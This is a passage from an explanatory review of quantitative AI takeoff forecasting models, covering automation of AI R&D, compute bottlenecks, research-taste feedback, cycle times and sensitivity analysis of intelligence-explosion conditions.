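Thomas Kwa found in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that this parameter could move the forecast from 2028 to 2049. Setting the factor to 1, which makes the trend a plain exponential in effective compute, gives the later date. With Kokotajlo's settings, the same change delays the date by only five years, from 2029 to 2034. If he also assumes the recent doubling time of about four months, the exponential gives 2030. Much of the difference between the two delays probably comes from the guessed target, which was about 3 work-years for Kokotajlo at the time and 125 in the setting Kwa discussed. Later doublings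 also take longer because growth in chips and staff slows in the model.

That target is also hard to estimate. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of it from 3 years to 1 because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). After METR's new figures, he also cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's changes, along with new results, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

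### Kwa's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Kwa wanted a model that was easier to understand and didn't depend on time horizon. His has 8. It keeps the growth law for software but divides human labour L by the share of research tasks that AI can't yet do. In the notation used so far:

dS/dt = constant · (L / (1 − f))^(λα) · C^(λ(1−α)) · S^(1−β)

Here f is the share of tasks that AI has automated. If AI does half the tasks at negligible cost, people can concentrate on the rest, and the company gets twice as much labour on each. A second equation makes f rise along an S-shaped curve as effective compute C × S grows:

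ln(f / (1 − f)) = v · (ln(C × S) − ln E)

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly better AI turns into more automation. Kwa calls his values educated guesses:

| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Software efficiency in January 2026 | growing 5-fold a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
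| Weight of labour, α | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Duplication, λ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Idea difficulty, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then ever more slowly |

The result is easy to check roughly by hand. Raising the share of tasks AI has automated from 37.5% to 99% increases the left side of the second equation by 5.1. With 1/v at its midpoint of about 2.85, this requires effective compute to grow about two million-fold. At the starting rate of 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), that takes 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. The note gives the simulation's median as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another. The simulated date is probably later because chips and staff grow more slowly after 2029.

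Kwa made three assumptions that he considers conservative: AI never automates the last fraction of the work, it can't make up for the tasks it can't do by doing more of the others, and the trend has no built-in bend. The date depends mainly on β and on how slowly automation proceeds. A β of 0.9 alone gives about 2034, and Kwa thinks a date after 2036 would require both a high β and slow automation.

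Lifland thought the model gave an implausibly high probability that 99% automation would arrive before 2040. Kwa, who had built the model and written it up in about 15 hours, replied that his overall view was less certain than the model's forecast. Another commenter objected that Kwa seemed to treat a narrower range of dates as an improvement in itself. If reality is uncertain, removing the parameter that represents the uncertainty makes a model more precise but not more accurate. Kwa answered that direct measurement would avoid relying on the poorly understood link between time horizon and useful work.

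### Replacing time horizon with measured speed-up

The direct measure is uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies people's output. Kwa argued that even rough uplift figures are already evidence against the most distant forecast dates. In his model, if uplift was 1.6 at the start of 2026, AI had automated 37.5% of the work by then. If the share was at most 20% a year earlier and automation follows an S-shaped curve, it must be rising steeply. On these assumptions, Kwa estimated that coding would be almost fully automated before about 2045, even without a bend in the horizon trend.

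Lifland doubted that uplift could narrow the range much. He thought there was very little evidence about its current level or its trend, and no good reason to trust the S-shaped curve. He also said the 1.6 on the team's website should have been 1.8. The calculation is sensitive to the guessed starting share. If the rise in Kwa's example continued at the same yearly pace, AI would automate 95% of the work after about four years. With a share of 10% at the start of 2025, instead of 20%, it would take only two. Lifland did agree that measured uplift might become the better basis by the end of 2026.

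In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead switched to giving most weight to coding uplift, with time horizon and company revenue as alternatives. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) names two "huge weaknesses" of time horizon: nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough, and people disagree about the bend in its trend. The simplest version of their new method extrapolates uplift minus 1, which is the gain over working without AI. Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, a gain that doubles every 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The gain must therefore rise from 1 to 19, or 4.2 doublings, which takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028.

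The shape of the trend matters far less over 4.2 doublings than over 15.9. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the forecast is 18 months, and if each takes 10% more, it is 25. But the starting value now matters a great deal. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound for today's uplift is 1.04, from a METR study that METR thinks was biased downwards. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. With the other two inputs unchanged, starting from 1.04 gives about 45 months and starting from 4 gives about 13.

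Kokotajlo found it encouraging that uplift, revenue and time horizon gave him nearly the same date, since he had guessed the inputs before seeing the results. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the forecasters may still have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Their overall medians for the Automated Coder also differed, with Kokotajlo's at November 2027, Halstead's at January 2029 and Lifland's at January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

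Three months later METR published an estimate from inside Anthropic that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert to a 1.7-times speed-up from AI alone. In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive on the team, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Everyone on the team now expects AI that can replace every human researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

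The new evidence partly supports both Kwa and Lifland. As Kwa had hoped, direct measurement of the speed-up changed the forecast more than any debate about the curve. But the August model already relied mainly on uplift and still did not predict the result, which fits Lifland's warning about extrapolating uplift. The measurement is also hard to check. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, which would mean that AI caused less of it.

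## Replacing the model's structure

Varying an input shows how a forecast depends on it, but only within the equations that the modeller chose. For example, Davidson and Houlden's model multiplies labour by computing power, so enough labour can speed up research without limit, however little weight a user gives it. Testing that assumption requires a second version of the model, as does testing assumptions about how long each round of self-improvement takes and which of AI's abilities speeds up research.

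### When extra researchers need extra chips

AI researchers need computing power to run experiments. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, R = L^α · C^(1−α), doubling the number of researchers always raises research input by the same factor, 1.41 at the median α of 0.5, even if a million of them share one chip. Economists have a more general formula, the constant-elasticity production function:

R = (α · L^ρ + (1−α) · C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

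Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more computing power per employee. At σ = 1 the formula reduces to Davidson and Houlden's. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

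When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and this caps research. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and R approaches (1−α)^(1/ρ) · C, which is constant if the stock of chips is fixed. If σ and α are both 0.5, both inputs start at 1 and only L grows, then R = 1/(0.5/L + 0.5), which stays below 2 however large L gets.

The table applies the formula to the 900-fold rise in labour at the start of Davidson and Houlden's simulation. It assumes that labour and computing power have equal weight before the rise and keeps λ and β at their medians. The resulting figures do not appear in the published papers.

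| σ | Research input with 900 times the labour | Research input with unlimited labour | r after the 900-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | almost 0 |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 16 times | 512 times | 0.77 |
| 1 | 30 times | no limit | 1.2 |
| 2.58 | about 300 times | no limit | 2.4 |

At σ = 0.9 the cap is so high that research might never come near it, but r falls below 1 long before research would reach the cap, because labour's weight in the formula declines as labour becomes plentiful. If σ is below about 0.95, r drops below 1 on the first day of full automation. Progress would still jump that day, since research input rises 16-fold, but it would then slow. This result depends on where the equal weights apply. If they describe a company that already has its AI workforce, r starts at 1.2 and then declines.

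Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what it would take for software to grow explosively on fixed chips:

- **If σ is above 1**, λ must exceed β. The weight of labour drops out, because abundant AI labour eventually makes up for the missing chips. Davidson and Houlden's medians then give an r of 2.4.
- **If σ is exactly 1**, λα must exceed β, which is the usual condition that r is above 1.
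- **If σ is below 1**, β must be negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because even a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion.

### Estimating the elasticity from company spending

Whitfill and Wu were the first to estimate σ for leading AI companies. They gathered 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period computing power became much cheaper relative to staff. The more strongly the companies responded by using more computing power per employee, the higher σ must be:

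ln(C/L) = constant + σ · ln(wage / price of computing power)

This gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, when the relative price of computing power halves, a company uses six times as much of it per employee. Labour and computing power would be strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion.

But as the largest models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them, so the same computing power may produce less research. Whitfill and Wu built a second version of the model that counts how many experiments a company can do at close to the size of the largest training runs. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also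 rises.

The two estimates differ so much because the prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. A unit of computing power became cheaper, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as they would if it could replace staff. A large experiment became more expensive, but companies still spent a growing share on experiments, as they would if they couldn't do without them.

Whitfill and Wu also repeated both estimates with different data:

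| Data | σ, counting computing power | σ, counting large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case. That holds for the right-hand column, but 0.89 is below 1, while 2.58 is above it. An estimate of 0.89 implies a cap on research, although its standard error of 0.10 means the true value could easily be 1 or slightly more. Changing how one input's price is calculated can therefore reverse the answer, even in the version that favours an explosion.

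The weakest input is the computing power that companies used for research, which Whitfill and Wu could not observe. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on computing power for research as for training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. They warn that this could badly distort the estimate based on large experiments, because it effectively assumes that the number of such experiments never changed.

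The second version adds training compute to the right-hand side of the equation. The left-hand side contains research compute, which is always a third of training compute, so the two cancel. The estimate then depends only on whether companies with the same training compute employed fewer people when staff were relatively expensive. They hardly did, so σ came out near zero, but the estimate contains no information about how much computing power they used for experiments.

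The higher estimate has a similar weakness. A company that trained larger models only because customers wanted them would look as if it were replacing staff with experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the growth of training explains much of the variation in their data. They add that if the simpler version were right, including training compute in the equation shouldn't change σ, but σ changes completely. They note, though, that the simpler version has the better data.

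Better records of research spending would help, but the two versions also make different assumptions about whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. If researchers could predict the results of a full-sized training run from one a thousandth as large, they could run a thousand times as many experiments, but Whitfill and Wu show that this would change neither their estimate of σ nor the condition for an explosion. Researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting from small experiments. More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem either, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs by the same factor.

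Chan and colleagues reviewed the question a year later and still called the evidence mixed. They concluded that a software intelligence explosion isn't possible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as training runs grow, but that nobody knows whether experiments do need it. Small experiments may miss what works at the largest scale, although researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments.

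Modellers use the constant-elasticity formula differently. Tadepalli applies it to research tasks and leaves out computing power for experiments, while the AI Futures Model applies it to coding labour and experiments. A reader's summary under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives a median ρ of −0.155, or a σ of about 0.87. According to the same summary, unlimited coding labour would speed up research by 2 to 201 times (90% range), so choosing this formula establishes that the speed-up has a limit but leaves the size of that limit very uncertain.

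### Adding the time that each cycle takes

The growth law also assumes that every software improvement speeds up research as soon as someone finds it. In practice, a company may have to train a new model before the improvement has any effect. Ord compares this delay to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres away. The volume seems to rise smoothly, but it rises in steps. Each step lasts about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to reach the microphone, whereas a step in AI research may last months.

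Ord first shows that progress can keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity, even in a smooth equation. His example is:

dA/dt = A · log(A)

The level of AI's ability, A, has a growth rate of log(A), which rises without limit but very slowly as A increases. If A starts at 10, it reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, at equal intervals of time. It eventually overtakes any exponential but remains finite on every date. This equation could hold if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity were proportional to the logarithm of that number.

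Models based on a power law can't produce this kind of growth. If A is raised to any power above 1, even 1.001, ability reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord thinks there is only a narrow range of smooth equations between an exponential and a finite-date infinity, and that duplicated work or harder ideas could easily push progress out of it. The range is much wider if each cycle takes time.

He then replaces the smooth equation with a series of separate cycles. In each one, AI researchers improve the system and the improved system starts the next cycle. Ord calls the length of a cycle the "generation time". His theorem is that ability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

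- The cycles get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time.
- The gains from all the cycles, added together, have no upper limit.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. If cycles last 1 month, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, so ability stays finite on every date even if each cycle multiplies it by a huge and growing factor. If they last 1 month, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they total two months, and ability grows without limit within that time even if each cycle adds only the same small amount.

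Eth and Davidson's calculations already included training getting faster as software improves. But Ord thinks it very unlikely that any important cycle can shrink towards zero. Some cycles are short, such as an AI rewriting the tools around itself in seconds, but he expects the gains from such cycles to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Chan and colleagues mention possible ways around long training runs, such as repeatedly improving one model after its main training, but add that nobody knows how far these can go.

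The table below uses Davidson and Houlden's model to show how much this matters before growth in any version reaches infinity. It uses their medians, with r at 1.2 and no ceiling. In the versions with cycles, the same AI researchers work until the next model is ready, and the new model includes every improvement they found. The entries are total doublings of software, calculated for this comparison from the growth law.

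| Time since full automation | Instant feedback | One-month cycles | Three-month cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 6 months | 23 | 16 | 11 |
| 9 months | 49 | 27 | 17 |
| 12 months | infinite | 42 | 24 |

With three-month cycles, the first year contains 24 doublings, or three years of AI progress at recent rates. The true figure is probably between those in the first and last columns, because a company can use some improvements, such as more efficient code for running models, without training a new model.

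Progress still accelerates after this change, with the four three-month cycles producing 5.0, 5.6, 6.3 and 7.2 doublings. If x stands for S^β, each cycle turns x into x + k · x^r, where k depends on the cycle's length. The percentage gain in x therefore rises from cycle to cycle exactly when r is above 1. This is the same threshold as in the smooth model, but crossing it no longer sends x to infinity in a finite time.

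Ord expects an intelligence explosion to pass through several phases. Progress starts as an exponential at human speed. As AI takes over the research, the cycles get shorter and growth becomes superexponential. Once the cycles can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential if each cycle still improves ability by the same percentage, or into a straight line if each cycle adds only a fixed amount. Finally, progress levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

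A slower phase of this kind could still be dangerous. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress. His argument is strongest against forecasts that rely on the last few weeks before a predicted infinity, and much weaker against forecasts of a few years' progress in one year.

It also changes what forecasters should measure. Doubling time can fall towards zero while cycle time stays the same, if each cycle contains more and more doublings. A company that reports ever shorter doubling times might therefore be far from the conditions for infinite growth. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report how long their cycles take, especially for the main training run and for later reinforcement learning. He adds that measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth would reach infinity, since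 that also depends on how the process behaves beyond that period.

The AI Futures Project has since made a similar change. Its original model assumed that computing power for experiments would be the main constraint, and Kokotajlo listed limits on the speed of sequential work as something to think about more. In August 2026 the project began simulating the training run needed to put software improvements to use. After this change, its forecast takeoff was somewhat slower, and very fast takeoffs were less likely. Halstead also allowed for delays nobody has thought of by giving each simulated takeoff a 25% chance of a six-month minimum length.

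### Replacing extra copies with research taste

Davidson and Houlden express every software improvement as a number of extra AI researchers. The team behind the AI Futures Model considers this an unnatural unit, because it expects a software intelligence explosion to come mainly from better research taste. By that it means skill at choosing research directions and experiments, and at learning from the results. A researcher with twice the taste gets twice the value from the same experiments. The model therefore uses:

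research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

The model calculates experiment throughput from coding labour and computing power, using the constant-elasticity formula with σ below 1. Once AI has automated coding, adding more coding labour helps less and less because the company runs short of computing power for experiments. The model then multiplies throughput by taste, so this shortage doesn't cap the gains from better taste. If the model put taste inside the formula with coding labour, a fixed stock of chips would limit the gains from both.

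After coding is fully automated, takeoff has two stages. In the first, AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher, at which point AI can replace every researcher at the company. In the second, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence, meaning it far outperforms the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Better taste alone is enough to accelerate progress if taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

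This can be written as another comparison of two exponents. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. With chips fixed, software grows at a rate proportional to S^(m−β), so m takes the place of λα in Davidson and Houlden's model. One doubling of taste requires 1/m doublings of software, which gives:

next doubling time of taste = last doubling time × 2^(β/m − 1)

Lifland's median inputs in December 2025 were an m of 0.248 and a β of 0.315. Each doubling of taste therefore takes about 20% longer than the last. The ratio m/β is 0.79, compared with Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 for r, so the median forecast changes from accelerating progress to slowing progress. But the two models measure software differently, so their values of β aren't directly comparable.

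With Lifland's inputs, progress accelerates through taste alone in 38% of the simulations. In 17%, it accelerates at least as strongly as in the AI 2027 model, where each doubling of research speed took about 70% as long as the one before. The AI Futures Model also includes growth in computing power, so AI can reach superintelligence quickly even in runs where taste alone wouldn't cause acceleration.

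With Lifland's inputs, the December model gives a median of 5 years from automated coding to superintelligence. His overall judgement was 2 years, and Kokotajlo's was 1.5. Lifland shortened the forecast by judgement, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and producing chips and with automating the wider economy. He also thought a company with vast amounts of AI labour would switch to research that needs fewer experiments, which the model doesn't allow for. He expected that correcting unknown mistakes in the model would lengthen the forecast, but gave this less weight.

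### How fast does taste improve?

The length of takeoff is very sensitive to how quickly AI's taste improves. The model measures taste in standard deviations above the median human researcher, and the "taste slope" sets how many standard deviations AI gains as effective compute grows. Another input converts those standard deviations into research value. In the December model, the best researcher in a thousand got 3.7 times as much value from each experiment they chose as the median researcher did.

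The team first estimated the slope from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. In August 2026, it also had early results from P-Zero Research, which was testing research taste directly. Halstead reported that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on the company's tasks, all of which have checkable answers. Lifland raised both of his inputs slightly, and the AI Futures Project published the new values alongside those of his colleagues.

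The last column below is calculated from the formula above, with m scaled in proportion to the slope and to the logarithm of the value ratio, and everything else kept at Lifland's December medians.

| Forecaster | Taste slope | Value of top researcher's experiments relative to median | Each doubling of taste compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 | about 20% longer |
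| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August | 3 | about 4 | 11% shorter |

Lifland's small revisions remove about two thirds of the slowdown. His colleagues' values turn it into acceleration, although their full forecasts also use their own values for other inputs. All of these estimates are close to the threshold, as is Davidson and Houlden's r of 1.2. Moving the feedback from extra copies to taste replaces one disputed input, the conversion into extra copies, with another, the rate at which taste improves.

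An advantage of using taste as an input is that researchers can test it by asking people and AI systems to predict which experiments will work. But those tests cover abilities near the human range, and the model extends the same exponential far beyond it. The reader who summarised the model questioned whether a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas 50 times as good. A team member cited a survey of 12 people, whose answers implied that each standard deviation improves taste by about the same percentage near the top of the human range as in the middle. Those answers support the exponential among humans but can't show whether it holds for superhuman AI.

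Another commenter argued that taste is a collection of rules of thumb learned from experiments, rather than a general skill, and that these rules go out of date as the field moves on. On this view, reading every textbook would give an AI a good start, but only new experiments could keep its judgement current. If that is right, taste depends on computing power, and the model is wrong to leave it outside the cap. An experiment could test this by measuring how quickly an AI's predictions get worse as the methods it judges move away from those it learned on.

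### Remodelling changed the forecast more than evidence did

The AI Futures Project replaced its own model, which gives a direct measure of how much a model's structure can affect its forecast. Between the AI 2027 forecast and December 2025, the project's median date for full coding automation moved five years later compared with the old model's superexponential curve, and just over three years later compared with its exponential curve.

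*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that improvements to the model changed the team's views more than new evidence did. Slower growth than expected in the 80% time horizon accounted for about 0.6 years of the five-year difference. Most of the rest came from constraints that the old model had left out, such as computing power for experiments, and from a lower estimate of how much AI helps. Kokotajlo thought that, for now, disputes about how to model takeoff would also matter more than evidence about particular inputs.

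Evidence mattered more in the following months, when it helped bring Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward by more than a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues report a shift of similar size for Lifland. These shifts were still smaller than the change from rebuilding the model.

Lifland had partly anticipated the problem. The more detailed version of the old model gave a median of December 2028, but he forecast 2030 himself, to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify. With his inputs, the new model gives only a 9% chance that a superhuman coder will arrive before the median date from the old model's simpler version. Running the old model thousands more times with different inputs wouldn't have revealed the error, because every run would have left out the same constraints.

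## Varying all the inputs together

Even with the equations chosen, a forecast depends on several uncertain inputs, and some matter far more than others. The simplest way to find out which matter most is to change one input at a time, keep the others at their best guesses and record how far the forecast moves. Borgonovo (2022), in *Mind the Assumptions*, classifies these tests as local methods because they describe the model only near one set of values. They can miss inputs that matter only in combination.

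### Why the starting point matters

Suppose that progress accelerates only if two conditions both hold, and that each has an independent 50% chance of holding. A forecaster who starts with neither holding and changes one at a time will see no difference, and would conclude that neither condition matters on its own. If the forecaster instead starts with both holding, changing either one stops the acceleration, so the same test on the same model would lead to the opposite conclusion.

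Monte Carlo simulation doesn't need a starting point, because the modeller draws every input at random from a probability distribution. Borgonovo demonstrates it on a 1913 formula for how many units a company should order at once:

order size = √(240 × monthly demand × setup cost / unit price)

With a demand of 4,500, a setup cost of 3.5 and a price of 75, the answer is about 224 units. When all three inputs vary within plausible ranges, the answer falls between about 100 and 400 units.

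### How a Sobol index works

The spread of results shows how uncertain the forecast is, but not which input is responsible. For that, modellers use the Sobol index, the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if they learned one input exactly:

S_i = 1 − E[Var(Y | x_i)] / Var(Y)

Y is the output and x_i is one of the inputs. Var(Y) is the variance of Y when every input is uncertain, Var(Y | x_i) is the variance that remains once x_i is known, and E averages that remaining variance over the possible values of x_i.

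In the example with two conditions, let Y be 1 if progress accelerates and 0 if it doesn't. The chance of acceleration is 1/4. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which here is 3/16. If the forecaster learns that the first condition fails, Y is certainly 0 and no variance remains. If the forecaster learns that it holds, the chance of acceleration becomes 1/2 and the variance 1/4. The average of 0 and 1/4 is 1/8, so:

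S_1 = 1 − (1/8) / (3/16) = 1/3

The second condition also has an index of 1/3. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the two conditions and disappears only when the forecaster learns about both.

Most models are too complicated for this arithmetic, so modellers estimate the index from pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair use the same value of one input, but each draws its own random values for all the others. The correlation between the paired results, across many pairs, is that input's index.

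The size of the interactions depends on the question. In the order-size formula, the three indices add up to about 0.99, so interactions account for only about 1% of the variance. They can still be large at the extremes. With the price at its lowest, raising demand and setup cost together from the bottom of their ranges to the top increases the order by about 271 units, while the increases from raising each alone add up to only 201. Such combinations are rare in random draws, so they contribute little to the variance. Interactions are often much larger for a yes-or-no question, because the answer can depend on several things being true at once.

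### Two conditions for an explosion

The most complete analysis of this kind for takeoff is Tadepalli's. It starts from an objection to Jones's law, in which research labour is a single quantity and enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and so divides AI research into tasks and follows two kinds of progress:

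- Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.
- Efficiency is how much work AI produces per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do.

Tadepalli treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a task, so an AI that starts writing better code at the same cost counts as more efficient, not more capable. The objection about the students therefore still applies to each task, but it is less serious there than for research as a whole.

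The model keeps the numbers of human researchers and chips fixed. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold research back. When AI can do a share f of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can multiply research output by no more than:

1 / (1 − f)^(1/(1−σ))

At Tadepalli's baseline σ of 0.61, the limit is about 6 if AI can do half the tasks and about 370 if it can do 90%.

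If only capability improves, the same chips supply the same amount of AI labour, spread over more tasks. With a fixed workforce, progress keeps slowing as ideas get harder to find.

To turn this into a threshold, let S be the level of AI software, as before. Efficiency grows in proportion to S^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks in proportion to S^(−μ). With λ and β from Jones's law, the two returns are:

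efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Efficiency returns and capability returns both resemble r. The first is the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and the second is the number of times the limit in the earlier formula doubles. Progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1, and in the long run the smaller one determines how strongly it accelerates.

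Davidson and Houlden start at full automation, whereas Tadepalli asks how fast the human share of the work is shrinking, which forecasters can try to measure today. But AI never takes over every task in Tadepalli's equations, so the model can't describe what happens after full automation.

### The six inputs

Nobody can measure η, μ, λ and β separately, but Tadepalli shows that the returns are also ratios of growth rates:

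efficiency returns = efficiency growth / growth in research staff

capability returns = k × s × time-horizon growth / ((1 − σ) × growth in research staff)

The growth rates in the table are logarithms, so a rate of 0.92 means efficiency multiplies by e^0.92, or about 2.5, every year. The last column follows from the two formulas, with the other inputs held at their baselines.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Returns at the low and high ends |
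|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | efficiency: 0.49 and 2.35 |
| Growth in research staff | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | efficiency: 1.44 and 0.80 |
| Time-horizon growth | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | capability: 2.8 and 4.2 |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth, s | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | capability: 2.3 and 5.3 |
| Distribution of task lengths, k | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | capability: 1.4 and 4.9 |
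| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | capability: 1.3 and 7.9 |

At the baselines, efficiency returns are 1.07 and capability returns are 3.45, so both conditions hold. Changing one input at a time prevents an explosion only for the first two inputs, since capability returns stay above 1 throughout the last four rows. But lowering k to 0.52 and σ to 0 together reduces capability returns to 0.5, which also prevents an explosion.

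The input k converts METR's time horizons into a share of research work. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer, so the conversion depends on how much of the work consists of long tasks. When k is 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon transfers 60% of the remaining human work to AI. When k is 0.52, each doubling transfers 30%. Both values come from the same 96 METR tasks, none of which took people longer than 18.5 hours. Fitting a curve to only the 15 tasks longer than four hours gives 1.31, and starting the curve at one hour gives 0.52.

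The baseline for efficiency growth is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to an estimate of 1.17 by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who used the falling prices of open models to estimate the decline in computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions. This estimate best matches what the model requires because it concerns running AI, but it covers few AI models and a short period. The other three, each weighted one-sixth, concern training. Two are close to the average, at 0.99 for language models and 0.92 for computer vision. The last, also by Gundlach and colleagues, is only 0.09. It comes from retraining older designs with and without particular innovations, and it counts only the gains that don't depend on the scale of training.

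Whether efficiency returns are above or below 1 depends on these weights. If all four estimates counted equally, efficiency growth would be 0.79 and returns would be 0.92. Without the lowest estimate, growth would be 1.08 and returns would be 1.26.

### What 200,000 draws show

Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times:

| | Baseline | Median draw | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
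|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

An explosion therefore occurs in 49% of the draws. In 37%, only capability improves fast enough. In 7%, only efficiency does, and in the remaining 7%, neither does.

The median for capability returns is well below the baseline because the ranges for k and σ extend much further down than up. The middle of σ's range, for example, is about 0.42 rather than 0.61. Quoting 3.45 with the interval from 0.60 to 8.22 therefore combines a best guess with a distribution whose median is lower.

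Either condition alone would overstate how often an explosion happens. If the two conditions were independent, both would hold in 56% × 85%, or about 48%, of the draws. The actual figure is slightly higher because growth in research staff appears in both formulas, so slow staff growth raises both returns.

Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. Tadepalli considers this more robust than the 49%, because it doesn't depend on whether either number falls just above or below 1.

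The Sobol indices for whether an explosion occurs are:

| What the forecaster learns exactly | Share of variance removed |
|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 45% |
| Growth in research staff | 11% |
| Distribution of task lengths, k | 2% |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 2% |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth, s | 1% |
| Time-horizon growth | 0% |
| All five inputs other than efficiency growth | 24% |

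The five smaller indices add up to 16%, and interactions among those inputs account for another 8%. Adding the share from efficiency growth alone brings the total to 69%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency growth and the other five inputs.

The draws show where these interactions come from. In the fifth of the draws with the slowest efficiency growth, an explosion essentially never happens, whatever the values of the other five inputs. In the fifth with the fastest growth, it happens 85% of the time, and whether it happens depends on the other inputs. Knowing those five inputs exactly would still leave 76% of the variance. The index of 45% therefore understates how much depends on efficiency growth.

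Tadepalli concludes that measuring efficiency growth in leading models is the most useful next step, and suggests that a government wanting to prevent an explosion could slow efficiency progress in particular. Cutting efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough at the baseline, but the cut would have to be 60% at the top of the 95% interval. A regulator would therefore need that measurement of efficiency growth before choosing the policy.

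### Why 49% is not a probability

Tadepalli says that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The distributions cover the range of published evidence and don't express how likely anyone thinks each value is. For example, nobody has estimated σ for research tasks. Its range comes from other models' assumptions and Whitfill and Wu's estimates of a related quantity. The simulation treats every value between 0 and 0.83 as equally likely.

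The evidence is also old, and the datasets cover different periods. Most of the data on staff growth start in late 2022, while the price data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and the training data go back to 2012. Tadepalli argues that even someone who fully accepted the model couldn't get a precise probability from data this noisy.

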